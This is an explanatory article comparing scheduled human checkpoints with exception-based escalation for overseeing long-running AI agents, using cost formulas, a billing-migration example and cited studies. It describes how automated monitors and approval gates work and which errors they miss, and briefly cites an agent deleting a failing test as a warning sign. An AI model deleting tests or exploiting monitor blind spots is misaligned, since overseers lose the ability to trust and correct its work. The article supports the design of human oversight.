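# Scheduled human checkpoints and exception-based escalation in long-running AI tasks

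## Two ways to bring a person back into a long task

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, which it uses to carry out a task one action at a time. Each action is a step, and the full sequence is the agent's trajectory. When a task is short, a person can read the result and ask again if it is wrong. A long-horizon task is harder to supervise because the agent takes many dependent steps over minutes, hours or days, nobody wants to watch them all, and an early mistake can spoil later steps that build on it.

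People who deploy agents on long tasks have two basic ways to decide when a run should stop for a person. A scheduled checkpoint is a stop for human review at a point fixed before the run begins, such as after fifty steps, after an hour or at a milestone. Exception-based escalation hands a decision to a person only when evidence during the run triggers it, such as the agent's own uncertainty, an error, an alert from a monitoring program or an exceeded budget.

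Suppose an engineering team asks a coding agent to move a company's billing records from an old database to a new one, and the job takes three hours. In the first hour, the agent reads the old code, writes rules for converting the records and tries them on a sample of invoices. In the second, it rewrites the programs that use the records. In the third, it converts the full archive. A team that relies on scheduled checkpoints might stop the run at minute 60 to look at the sample, and again at minute 120, before the full conversion starts. A team that relies on escalation schedules no stops, but tells the agent to ask when in doubt and sets up an alert for a test that fails three times in a row.

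Two things then go wrong. At minute 40 the agent writes a rule that rounds every price to whole cents, although the company charges some customers fractions of a cent per item. This is a silent error, because no test covers it, the agent expresses no doubt and no alert goes off. A reviewer at minute 60 might spot it in the sample. With escalation alone, a customer may be the first to notice. At minute 75 the agent finds that thousands of old invoices do not record a currency. With escalation, the agent stops and asks. With scheduled checkpoints alone, it picks a currency and carries on for another 45 minutes before anyone looks.

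### What causes the stop

Agent products offer several kinds of stop, and their names do not always make clear whether a stop is a scheduled checkpoint or an exception-based escalation. A workable test is whether someone could have marked the stop on an outline of the task before the run started. If so, it is a checkpoint, and if not, it is an escalation.

| Stop | What causes it | Where it belongs |
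|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The agent has proposed a plan and has not yet taken the first step | Scheduled |
| Interval or milestone review | A set number of steps, a set time or a finished stage | Scheduled |
| Review at the end | The agent reports that it has finished | Scheduled, at the last possible place |
| Approval gate | The agent is about to take an action of a listed kind | Between the two |
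| Agent question | The agent lacks information, access or confidence | Exception |
| Monitor alert | A separate program flags a step or a trajectory | Exception |
| User interruption | A person watching the run decides to step in | Exception, with the person as the trigger |

The common default is to review the work at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found that most ran every step without asking for confirmation. Some could pause, but they did so because they needed a login or payment details to continue. Such a pause brings a person back to the task but gives them no reason to check the earlier steps.

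Agent questions are a mixed category for the same reason. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) breaks down half a million completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by why the agent stopped. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is cut off.) In 35% of cases, the agent asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 13% it asked for clarification of a vague request. Another 12% were requests for missing credentials or access, and 11% were requests for approval before acting. Claude classified the turns, so the percentages are rough, but they show that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how often it is unsure. User interruptions also have mixed causes. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing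 too much.

Approval gates are the hardest to classify. The person who sets one up names a kind of action in advance, and the agent must get permission each time before taking it, however confident it is. Claude Duet, a background assistant that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026, has typical gates. It asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. As with a scheduled checkpoint, the triggers are set beforehand, but when they occur depends on what the agent turns out to do. A gate on deletions might stop the billing job twice or two hundred times. A gate also doesn't respond to trouble, since a routine deletion triggers it just as a disastrous one does.

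This in-between position matters for reading the evidence because gates are very common. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026 included approval of individual actions during the run. They also describe how a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service, until the user approves them by reflex.

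That fatigue doesn't show that human review fails in general. Someone answering permission prompts judges one command at a time, with little context, and may have already done so dozens of times that afternoon. The reviewer at minute 60 of the billing job looks at a batch of converted invoices once, with time set aside for it. People who approve prompts without much thought might still do this review well, or they might do it badly for other reasons, such as having too much to read in one sitting. The case for or against scheduled review therefore has to rest on studies in which people did scheduled review.

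In computing, "checkpoint" also has an older meaning: a saved state from which a program can restart. Many coding agents save such states so that the user can undo their changes. Saving a state doesn't require a person or check whether the work is sound. If the billing agent saves its state at minute 60, the saved copy contains the rounding rule from minute 40. Saved states do make a human checkpoint easier to act on, because a reviewer who finds a fault can send the agent back to an earlier state instead of making it start again. Below, "checkpoint" means a stop for a person.

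### Cost, delay and coverage

A pattern's overhead includes the time people spend on its stops, the time the agent sits idle, and rework, meaning steps that someone must undo or repeat because an error was found late. Two ten-minute reviews of the billing job take twenty minutes of an engineer's time on every run, even when nothing is wrong. Escalation adds almost no overhead to a clean run, apart from false alarms, which are escalations that turn out not to need a person. Zhou and colleagues note that confirming every step can take as long as doing the task by hand, while confirming only at the end can mean doing the whole task twice.

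The number of times an agent stops for a person is a poor guide to how much human labour a task will take. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, a researcher argues that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

Delay has two parts. Detection delay is the time from an error to the stop that reveals it. For the rounding rule, this is 20 minutes if the reviewer finds the error at minute 60, and 140 minutes if the team looks only at the end. Response delay is the time from the stop to a person's answer. If the agent asks about the missing currencies at minute 75 and the engineer is in a meeting until minute 105, the response delay is 30 minutes. During that time, the agent either waits or continues on a guess that the engineer may later reject. Scheduled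 stops usually have the longer detection delay, but their response delay can be shorter because the engineer knows when to be at her desk.

Coverage is the share of consequential errors that a pattern brings to a person able to correct them. If a month of runs contains ten such errors and the stops bring seven of them to someone who can still fix them, coverage is 70%. An alert to a colleague with no authority over the billing system doesn't add to coverage, nor does a review held after the wrong invoices have gone out. An error counts as covered even if the person overlooks it, as the reviewer at minute 60 might overlook the rounded prices on her screen.

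### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Both patterns are older than AI agents, and aviation researchers studied them once airliners carried computers that could fly most of a route. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum, Billings (1991) described a continuum from manual control to autonomous operation and defined two arrangements towards the automated end. Under management by consent, the automation works on its own towards goals the pilot has set, but needs the pilot's consent before each new phase of flight and before certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation performs every action the mission requires unless the pilot objects.

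These terms do not exactly match the points at which an AI agent stops. Consent before a phase of flight is a scheduled checkpoint, whereas consent before a critical procedure is closer to an approval gate, and Billings used one name for both. His "exception" is the pilot's objection, which corresponds to a user interrupting an agent. Exception-based escalation has a different origin. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces it to factory management and to Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked the departures from past averages, good and bad. In the 1970s, researchers on supervisory control, the study of people overseeing automated processes, adopted the principle and gave the assistant's job to a computer.

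Dekker and Woods add a distinction that also applies well to agents. They use "anomaly" for a departure from what is expected in the process itself, and "exception" for a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is not handling the situation well, or will not. For a coding agent, a failed test is an ordinary anomaly, since agents routinely run tests, see them fail and repair the code. An exception is closer to the agent trying the same repair for the fourth time, or deleting the test. A trigger that fires on every error message will therefore produce mostly false alarms, but the judgement a person would want from a trigger is much harder to reduce to a threshold.

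On Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, a machine at level five acts only if the supervisor approves. At level six, it acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action within a limited time. Two agent products can therefore show a user the same question, but if the user doesn't answer, one halts and the other proceeds.

Billings saw merit in management by consent because it kept pilots aware of what the aircraft was about to do. He worried that management by exception would leave them with so little to do for long periods that their attention would drift. He thought inventing chores for them wouldn't help, since pilots would resent the chores and find ways to avoid them. But he thought consent was useful only if it was informed, and he called for research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. A decade later, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied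 the problem in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to the machine's proposals under varying time pressure and with different displays.

### How long agents run unattended

Reports on AI agents give both running time and task length in hours, and the two are easy to confuse. Running time is how long the agent works before it stops. Task length is usually how long the same task would take a person.

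Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures cover interactive sessions in a single product, with a user available to answer or interrupt. For long multi-step tasks more generally, Zhou and colleagues describe 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes as typical.

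Some newer systems have no obvious end to their runs. Claude Duet works on its own cloud computer and continues after the user closes the app. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, described a mode for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that would keep working until someone put it to sleep, creating its own follow-up tasks. OpenAI was testing the mode in late August 2026 and had not released it. An agent like that has no fixed end point at which a person could review its work.

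Total running time has grown as well. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The figure adds up many agents working in parallel, so it doesn't show how long any one of them runs. But even if researchers did nothing except watch agents, one at a time each, they could watch only about a third of that work as it happened.

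The much larger numbers in circulation measure the length of tasks, not how long an agent runs alone. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, METR put it at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Later models have scored high enough that *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions.

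An agent that succeeds half the time also leaves plenty for people to do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

If an agent works four times as fast as a person, an hourly checkpoint lets it do as much work as a person does in half a day before anyone reviews it, and a faster model next year will do more. Stopping after a set number of steps, or at a milestone such as the converted sample of invoices, ties the review more closely to the amount of work at risk.

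## The case for scheduled checkpoints

Some errors, such as the rounding rule in the billing job, trigger no escalation. A scheduled review can catch them because it takes place whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

Fixing those errors at the end takes a lot of work, since every program that the billing agent rewrites after minute 40 will be built for rounded prices. *Sherlock* (2025), a paper from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, describes how a wrong or partly correct output at one step can spread through later stages and grow. It also notes that checking every step adds a lot of delay and cost.

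Zhou and colleagues heard the same complaint from users before they modelled the problem. Eight people supervised three existing agents on five tasks, including booking travel, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and playing a cooking game. They checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let the user take control at any moment, but six people said this left them unsure when to look. They would have had to keep watching to catch a mistake as it happened, and then the agent would have saved them little effort. The most common mistake was also easy to miss. The agent's list of actions recorded a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

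Agents don't make up for this by checking their own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports on seven models working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Depending on the model, the agent ran a recognisable check after 7% to 17% of the turns in which it made edits. When the software running the agent sent it periodic reminders, a check followed within two turns 65% to 81% of the time. These were the agents' checks on themselves, and a check doesn't always find the fault, but the gap suggests that regular checking has to come from outside the agent.

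Automatic triggers can miss the same errors. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on 300 bug-fixing tasks with a monitor that intervenes when the agent's actions match a known bad pattern, such as looping. The agent failed 152 tasks, and the monitor never intervened in 35 of those. In these cases the agent had changed the wrong piece of code, written faulty logic or repaired only part of the bug, but its actions had not looked unusual. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might do better than one with fixed rules. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can request a review when it detects a failure, and scheduled reviews are kept as a safeguard against failures it misses. The reviewer in that design is another model.

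### How far apart to put the reviews

A simple calculation gives a sensible interval. Let e be the share of steps on which the agent makes a consequential error, c the cost of one review and r the cost of redoing one step. If someone reviews the work every k steps, the review costs c/k per step. The chance that an interval contains an error is about e·k. The error could fall anywhere in the interval, so on average the agent has to redo half of it, which costs r·k/2. Multiply the chance by the cost, divide by the k steps in the interval, and rework comes to e·r·k/2 per step. The total cost per step is therefore about:

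c/k + e·r·k/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to k is zero, which gives:

k = √(2c/(e·r))

If a review takes a minute (c = 60 seconds), the agent makes two errors per thousand steps (e = 0.002), and redoing a step takes ten seconds (r = 10), the best interval between reviews is about 77 steps. Reviews then add an average of about 0.77 seconds per step, and rework adds the same. Together they add roughly 15% to the running time of an agent whose steps take ten seconds each.

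The curve is flat near its lowest point, so halving or doubling the interval raises the total by only a quarter, from 1.55 to 1.94 seconds per step. Because k depends on the square root of e, a team that misjudges the error rate by a factor of four will be off by a factor of two in the interval, which raises the total by the same quarter. The team can also shift a review by a few dozen steps to reach a natural milestone without adding much to the total.

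The formula only works while e·k is small, because it allows for no more than one error per interval. In the example e·k is about 0.15, but an agent that went wrong on one step in ten would get an interval of 11 steps and make more than one error in it on average. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error, which people often fail to do. Finally, it counts only rework, which can't recall an invoice that a customer has already received. A review of such a step belongs just before it, whatever interval the formula gives.

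For the billing job, suppose the agent makes one consequential error in three hours and a review takes ten minutes. The best interval is then √(2 × 10 × 180) = 60 minutes, which is what the team chose. This result is rough because e·k is a third here. It also treats a minute of the engineer's time as equal to a minute of the agent's. If her minute is worth ten of the agent's, the best interval rises to 190 minutes, longer than the whole job, and she should review only at the end. Frequent review makes most sense when someone is waiting for the result or when rework is expensive.

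Only the fixed part of a review's length belongs in c, which is the time spent leaving other work, remembering what the task was and opening the right files. Longer intervals leave more steps to read, but if each step takes the same time to read, reading adds the same amount per step at any interval and doesn't affect the choice of interval. A short summary of the task and its state at each stop therefore does more to justify frequent reviews than a faster way of scrolling through the log.

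Teams also have to choose what counts toward the next checkpoint. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent reviews its own results at the end of a response if it has made ten tool calls or spent five minutes executing. The five minutes exclude idle time and time spent waiting for the user. The same exclusion makes sense for human reviews, since an agent that spends an hour waiting for a slow server has produced nothing new to review.

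### Older rules for crashes and hidden failures

Since 1974, programmers have used the same square-root formula to decide how often a long computer job should save its state. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* shows that, for a job that returns to its last save whenever it crashes, the best time between saves is √(2·Ts·Tf), where Ts is the time one save takes and Tf is the average time between failures. On an IBM computer Young knew, jobs failed about once every 14.7 hours and a save took 15 seconds, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives the same formula by a different method. The interval of 77 steps also comes from Young's formula, in different units, with a save of 60 seconds and a failure every 5,000.

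Young assumed that a crash is noticed immediately, so the job loses the work done since the last save, which averages half an interval. A silent error surfaces only at the next review, and the agent loses the work done since the error. That also averages half an interval, but only if the agent can return to the step just before the error. If the only saved state is from the previous review, the agent has to redo the whole interval. This doubles the expected rework for a given interval, which shortens the best interval from 77 steps to 55 and raises the minimum combined overhead of reviews and rework by about 40%.

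Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied this problem in supercomputers, where a flipped bit can corrupt data long before anyone finds out. Any copy saved after that contains the error, so the machine needs to keep several copies and go back to the last good one. In one scenario, the machine saves roughly every 100 minutes and keeps the last three copies. Over ten days of work, the risk that an error is found only after the last good copy has been discarded is about 1 in 2,600. If saving and recovery are ten times faster, the best interval falls below 35 minutes, so three copies cover much less time and the risk rises to about 1 in 2.

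A coding agent that saves often but keeps few versions could have the same problem. Aupy and colleagues avoid it by running a verification immediately before a save, so one copy is always known to be good. The equivalent for an agent is to keep the last version a person has reviewed, however many automatic saves follow.

Maintenance engineers face an even closer version of this problem with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a smoke alarm with a dead battery. Inspecting more often costs more money but reduces the time the equipment stays broken. According to *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies*, inspection at regular intervals is the most common policy and, under some models, the best one. Finding the exact interval requires a numerical search and knowledge of how failures are distributed over time, so engineers use simple approximations. Even spacing suits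 equipment that is equally likely to fail at any moment. If some parts of a task are much harder for an agent than others, it helps to choose each checkpoint separately.

### A model that places each stop

Zhou and colleagues built such a model from what they saw users do. At the end of a run, people confirmed whether the final screenshot matched what they wanted. If it did not, they diagnosed the problem by reading the history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They corrected the agent by telling it what to do instead, and the agent redid the work from that step. Of 40 trials in the formative study, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

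The model puts a time on each of these four stages and an accuracy on each step. Let V(i) be the least expected time from step i to the end of the task, given that the user has just verified step i. If the next stop is at step j, the expected time is the sum of three parts:

- the time to confirm step j;
- the chance that the agent gets everything from i to j right, multiplied by V(j);
- for each step m where the first error might be, the chance that it is there, multiplied by the time to diagnose steps i+1 to m, correct step m, redo steps m to j, and continue from the last good step, which is V(m−1).

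The chance that the first error is at step m is the product of the accuracies of the earlier steps, multiplied by the chance of an error at m. In this model, once one step is wrong, every later step is wrong until the user intervenes.

Since V depends on later values of V, the solver works backwards. The user always checks the last step, so nothing remains to be done after it. From the second-last step there is only one possible next stop. From the step before that, the solver compares two, and so on back to the start. The solver ignores correction time because every error needs correcting wherever the stops are.

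In a five-step example of the method, the agent's accuracy is 70% on the first two steps, 90% on the third and 85% on the last two, and each confirmation, diagnosis or redone step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 4, finishing takes about 1.5 units on average. From step 3, finishing takes about 3.1 units if the user stops at both steps 4 and 5, but about 2.4 if the user stops only at step 5, so the solver skips step 4. After step 1, the published schedule stops at steps 2, 3 and 5.

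Only part of that schedule follows from the published equation. A stop at step 3 adds one unit to every run that reaches it and, by hand calculation, saves only about 0.45 units of expected diagnosis and rework. Going straight from step 2 to step 5 is therefore better under the equation. The example illustrates well how the solver works, but it is not a good guide to how many stops a short task needs.

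Zhou and colleagues state that the model makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that a result is either right or wrong, that the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip ahead when looking for the error, and that confirming one step also confirms all the steps before it. The last assumption failed in their formative study, where participants did not identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. In three of those five, they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

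That expectation is often reasonable. A coding agent that breaks a test and repairs it three steps later has not made a consequential error, although the model would treat all work after the broken test as wasted. Anyone who uses the model or the simpler formula should count only the errors that the agent won't fix by itself. Counting every failed command would make the agent look much less reliable than it is and put the reviews too close together.

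### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Participants watched prepared runs of a simulated agent on a web page, with fixed execution times and errors copied from real agents. In one shopping run, the agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item. Each person did three kinds of task twice with different content, once with the model's intermediate stops and once with a single review at the end. Both runs in a pair had the error in the same position.

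| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by intermediate stops | Share of runs that would have no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% | 34% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% | 32% |
| Cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% | 31% |

(The last column is arithmetic: the accuracy multiplied by itself once for each step.)

Overall, intermediate stops cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.54%. Participants saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but they took 4.5% longer when it came late. Someone who looks only at the end has to have nearly the whole task redone after an early error. When the error comes late, there is little to redo, and the earlier stops have found nothing.

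Most participants (39 of 48) also preferred the stops to a single review at the end, and 77% disagreed that the stops disrupted the task. Participants spent more time on confirmation in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

The average saving of 36 seconds overstates the schedule's benefit in one respect, because every trial in the comparison contained an error. Each participant also did one trial without an error, so that they wouldn't learn to expect one every time, but the comparison excluded it. At the accuracies used to set the schedule, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and the additional stops can only add time to those runs. Averaged over all runs, the saving falls to about 24 seconds, before subtracting that added time.

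A second feature of the design, the choice of error positions, works the other way. The experimenters chose positions from the early, middle and late parts of the task. If accuracy is a constant 91% per step, the first error in a 12-step task is about twice as likely to fall in the first four steps as in the last four, because a run that has already gone wrong can't have its first error later. The stops save most when errors come early, so real runs with errors might benefit somewhat more than the average in the study.

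More importantly for choosing between the two patterns, the experiment compared scheduled stops with review at the end and had no escalation condition. Zhou and colleagues chose that baseline because most products work that way. An agent that asked a question when it found an item out of stock might have saved as much time with a single interruption. The result supports reviewing work during the run rather than only afterwards, but it isn't evidence that scheduled checkpoints work better than escalation.

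The participants also had nothing else to do. They spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent to execute steps, and a good part of the saving came from a 22% cut in redone work. People who answer email while an agent runs lose less from a redone step than people watching a loading screen, but each stop disrupts them more because they have to leave what they were doing. The trials lasted about four minutes, so nobody had to recall a task they had set in the morning. Research on people who leave the agent alone has mostly examined finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) measured how well people found errors when they came back to a completed run, and left checks during the run to future work.

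Zhou and colleagues ran simulations to compare more schedules than 48 people could try. Each step had a fixed chance of becoming a checkpoint, and they varied that chance from about one stop per task to a stop at nearly every step, averaging 5,000 runs for each setting. Completion time followed a U shape because too few stops led to a lot of redone work and too many led to a lot of confirmation. In all three tasks, the model's schedule took about as long as the best setting or slightly less.

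The model's schedule had the same number of stops as the best random schedule and performed only slightly better. So once the number of stops is about right, careful placement adds little, at least when every step is equally reliable. This helps teams that would rather use a fixed interval than run a solver. However, the simulation tested both kinds of schedule under the model's own assumptions about accuracy and timing, so it checks the solver but not how people behave.

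Placement matters more when the steps differ. In another simulation by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on a 16-step task fell to 75% for four steps, between stretches at 90% and 95%. The solver moved stops into those four steps. When confirmation took longer towards the end of the task, the solver spaced the later stops further apart. A team that knows the conversion rules are the hard part of its billing job can do the same without software, by reviewing the rules closely and the routine work afterwards less often.

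### What changes as agents get better

As agents make fewer errors, the best interval between checkpoints gets longer. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task and varied the per-step accuracy from 60% to 99%. At accuracies up to 70%, the solver placed a checkpoint at nearly every step. The number of checkpoints began to fall quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final review remained.

Under the square-root formula, if the error rate falls to a quarter, from 0.002 to 0.0005, the interval between reviews doubles from 77 steps to 155. A task twice as long then needs the same number of reviews as before. So if people respond to better agents by giving them much longer tasks, the number of reviews per task may not fall at all.

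A faster agent should complete more steps between reviews, but the reviews should come more often in clock time. If redoing a step takes five seconds instead of ten, the best interval rises from 77 steps to about 110, but the agent finishes them in 9 minutes instead of 13. An hourly schedule that suited the old model is therefore too infrequent for a faster one, unless the new model also makes fewer errors.

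An interval fixed in advance also can't account for differences in error rate between runs of the same agent. Wang and colleagues, who built the Cadence monitor, first tried fixed intervals with an automated reviewer that read the agent's recent steps and gave it advice. Of their 300 tasks, the agent had failed 155 when working alone. On those, the success rate was 24% with a review every 3 steps and 14% with one every 15. On the 145 it had solved alone, the rate was at least 88% at every interval, so frequent reviews mostly added computation. Some of the tasks it had failed might have succeeded on a second attempt without advice, but that wouldn't explain why the success rate fell as the interval grew.

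An interval of three steps is realistic only because the reviewer was a model. The reviewer was also a stronger model than the agent, so its advice may have been more useful than a peer's. Even with this reviewer, more frequent review helped only up to a point. A weaker agent solved 17% of the tasks alone, 26% with a review every 7 steps, and 34% with one every 5 steps. With a review every 3 steps, it solved 33% and needed twice as many calls to the reviewer.

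Cadence changes the interval between reviews. It starts at 5 steps, adds 2 after each review that finds nothing serious, up to a limit of 20, and returns to 5 when the reviewer rejects a step. With the same kinds of intervention, the agent solved 46% of the tasks at a fixed interval of 3 steps and 42% with the changing interval, a difference small enough to be chance. The changing interval required fewer than half as many reviews, about 6 per task instead of 12. That reduction would be the main advantage with a human reviewer, whose time costs far more than a model's, although nobody had to be interrupted for reviews in this experiment.

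## The case for escalation by exception

Most scheduled reviews find no errors. If a run makes two errors per thousand steps and is reviewed every 77 steps, about 86% of reviews find nothing, even though no other interval is more efficient. People who favour escalation would rather review only when the run shows signs of trouble.

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person sets the goal, reads what the agent reports and answers what it escalates. Much of the argument for this arrangement is that human attention is scarce. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that someone who has to approve every file write and command can't start a large task and walk away.

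Some evidence also suggests that most steps don't need human input. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the run. Reversible steps can also need human input, as the billing agent's rounding rule did while it could still be changed, before the invoices went out.

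Two ten-minute reviews in a three-hour job are far less work than approving every command, but they add up as one person supervises more agents. An engineer running ten such billing jobs at once would have 200 minutes of review to do in 180 minutes.

### What can trigger an escalation

The agent's own doubt is the most direct trigger for escalation. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents contact people, has the agent ask when its confidence in the next action falls below a set level. But an agent can resolve some doubts without a person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can first search existing records for missing information. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company recorded the missing currencies somewhere, and that one search finds them 60% of the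 time if it did. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask.

Missing access is easier to detect, since a login either works or fails. Teams can also prevent many of these stops by granting access before the run.

Tool failures are also easy to detect, but harder to interpret. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent that can stop and return control to the user when something fails, and it lists errors among the usual conditions for ending a run. Coding agents routinely fail tests, so their designers need to count repeated failures rather than respond to each one. *A2H* escalates when the agent enters a loop. According to Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents*, the OpenAI guide also recommends bringing in a person when an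 agent fails repeatedly.

A budget catches some of the same problems without anyone having to define a loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a limit of forty would stop that run halfway. The same limit would also stop an agent that wasn't stuck but had a larger task than expected. A budget also misses mistakes that use up little of it. In the paper's running example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, and the only changes it made in the outside world were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

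A monitor can raise an alert even when the agent notices nothing wrong. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Vorwerck describes as the default since August 2026, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks any that look harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a remedy for approval fatigue. Alerts go first to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the same thing. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. This monitor looks for harmful actions rather than mistaken ones, so it would probably not block the rounding rule.

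Finally, the user can interrupt. Only this trigger can draw on things the user knows but never wrote down, such as which customers pay fractions of a cent. But it requires someone to be watching, which escalation is supposed to make unnecessary.

*A2H* also escalates before irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, but that is an approval gate.

### The threshold rule

An agent with doubts still needs a rule for when to raise them. Let p be the probability that its next action is right, a the cost of asking a person, and w the cost of a wrong action. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)·w. If it asks, the cost is a. Asking is cheaper when (1 − p)·w is greater than a, which is the same as:

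p < 1 − a/w

If the loss from an error is 20 times the loss from a question, the threshold for acting is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. An agent that is 97% sure should act, since its expected loss is 0.6 times that of a question. At 90%, the expected loss is twice that of a question, so it should ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected loss if the agent accurately estimates its probability of being right.

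How sure the agent must be before acting without asking depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the interruption of a question. If a mistake is only twice as bad, the agent should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad, the agent has to be 99.99% sure, so in practice it will always ask, and the rule works as an approval gate.

Asking has drawbacks beyond the minute it takes to type an answer. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, counts the interruption, the time the work stands still and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. How much time is lost depends on what else the agent has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent with other work left can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it carries on. The billing agent could ask about the currencies at minute 75 and keep rewriting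 programs that don't use them.

The rule also assumes that the person's answer is right. If it is right with probability q, the expected loss from asking is a + (1 − q)·w and the threshold becomes q − a/w. The threshold is lower for a less reliable person, so an agent should ask that person less often. In the first example, it falls from 0.95 to 0.93 when q is 0.98.

If the agent misestimates p, its chance of being right, the effective threshold differs from the one that was set. For example, if the agent overestimates p by five percentage points, a threshold of 0.95 lets it act whenever its real chance of being right is above 0.90. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that most of the models they tested misjudged their own accuracy.

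### A hundred steps at 99%

Even a perfectly calibrated agent can follow this rule and still fail at a long task. Suppose the task takes 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. Every step clears the 0.95 threshold, so the agent never asks for help. The chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The rule is correct about each step. If an error does as much harm as asking 20 questions, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of 0.2 questions, which is too small to justify asking a question. But over 100 steps the expected loss adds up to 20 questions. One review of the whole run, if it caught every error in time, would be worthwhile as long as it was less of a burden than 20 questions. The rule leaves out such a review because it only compares one step with one question.

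Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because if every step has the same 99% chance, any threshold below 0.99 produces no questions and any threshold above it produces 100.

Real runs differ from this example in ways that mostly help. If the agent repairs half of its own errors, the chance that a run ends with no errors rises to about 61%. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more of the other runs have none. But a risk too small to justify a question at any one step can still become large over a long run.

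### Tracking the chance that the whole run succeeds

Supporters of escalation can reply that the agent should estimate its chance of completing the whole run correctly and ask a person when that estimate falls too low. A crude estimate multiplies the agent's confidence in each step since a person last checked the work. At 99% per step, the product is 95.1% after five steps and 94.1% after six, so with a threshold of 95% the agent would stop at every sixth step, just as it would with scheduled checkpoints. A running estimate is useful only if it varies with how well the run is going, so that the agent stops early when the run is going badly and otherwise continues without interruption.

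In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) develops a version that learns from evidence during the run. A small "junior" model works on an answer and can hand the job to a larger "senior" model at any point. At each step, the system records a signal, such as how evenly the junior spreads its probability over possible next words. Past runs with known outcomes show how common each signal is in successes and in failures. The system uses these frequencies and Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how likely the junior is to succeed.

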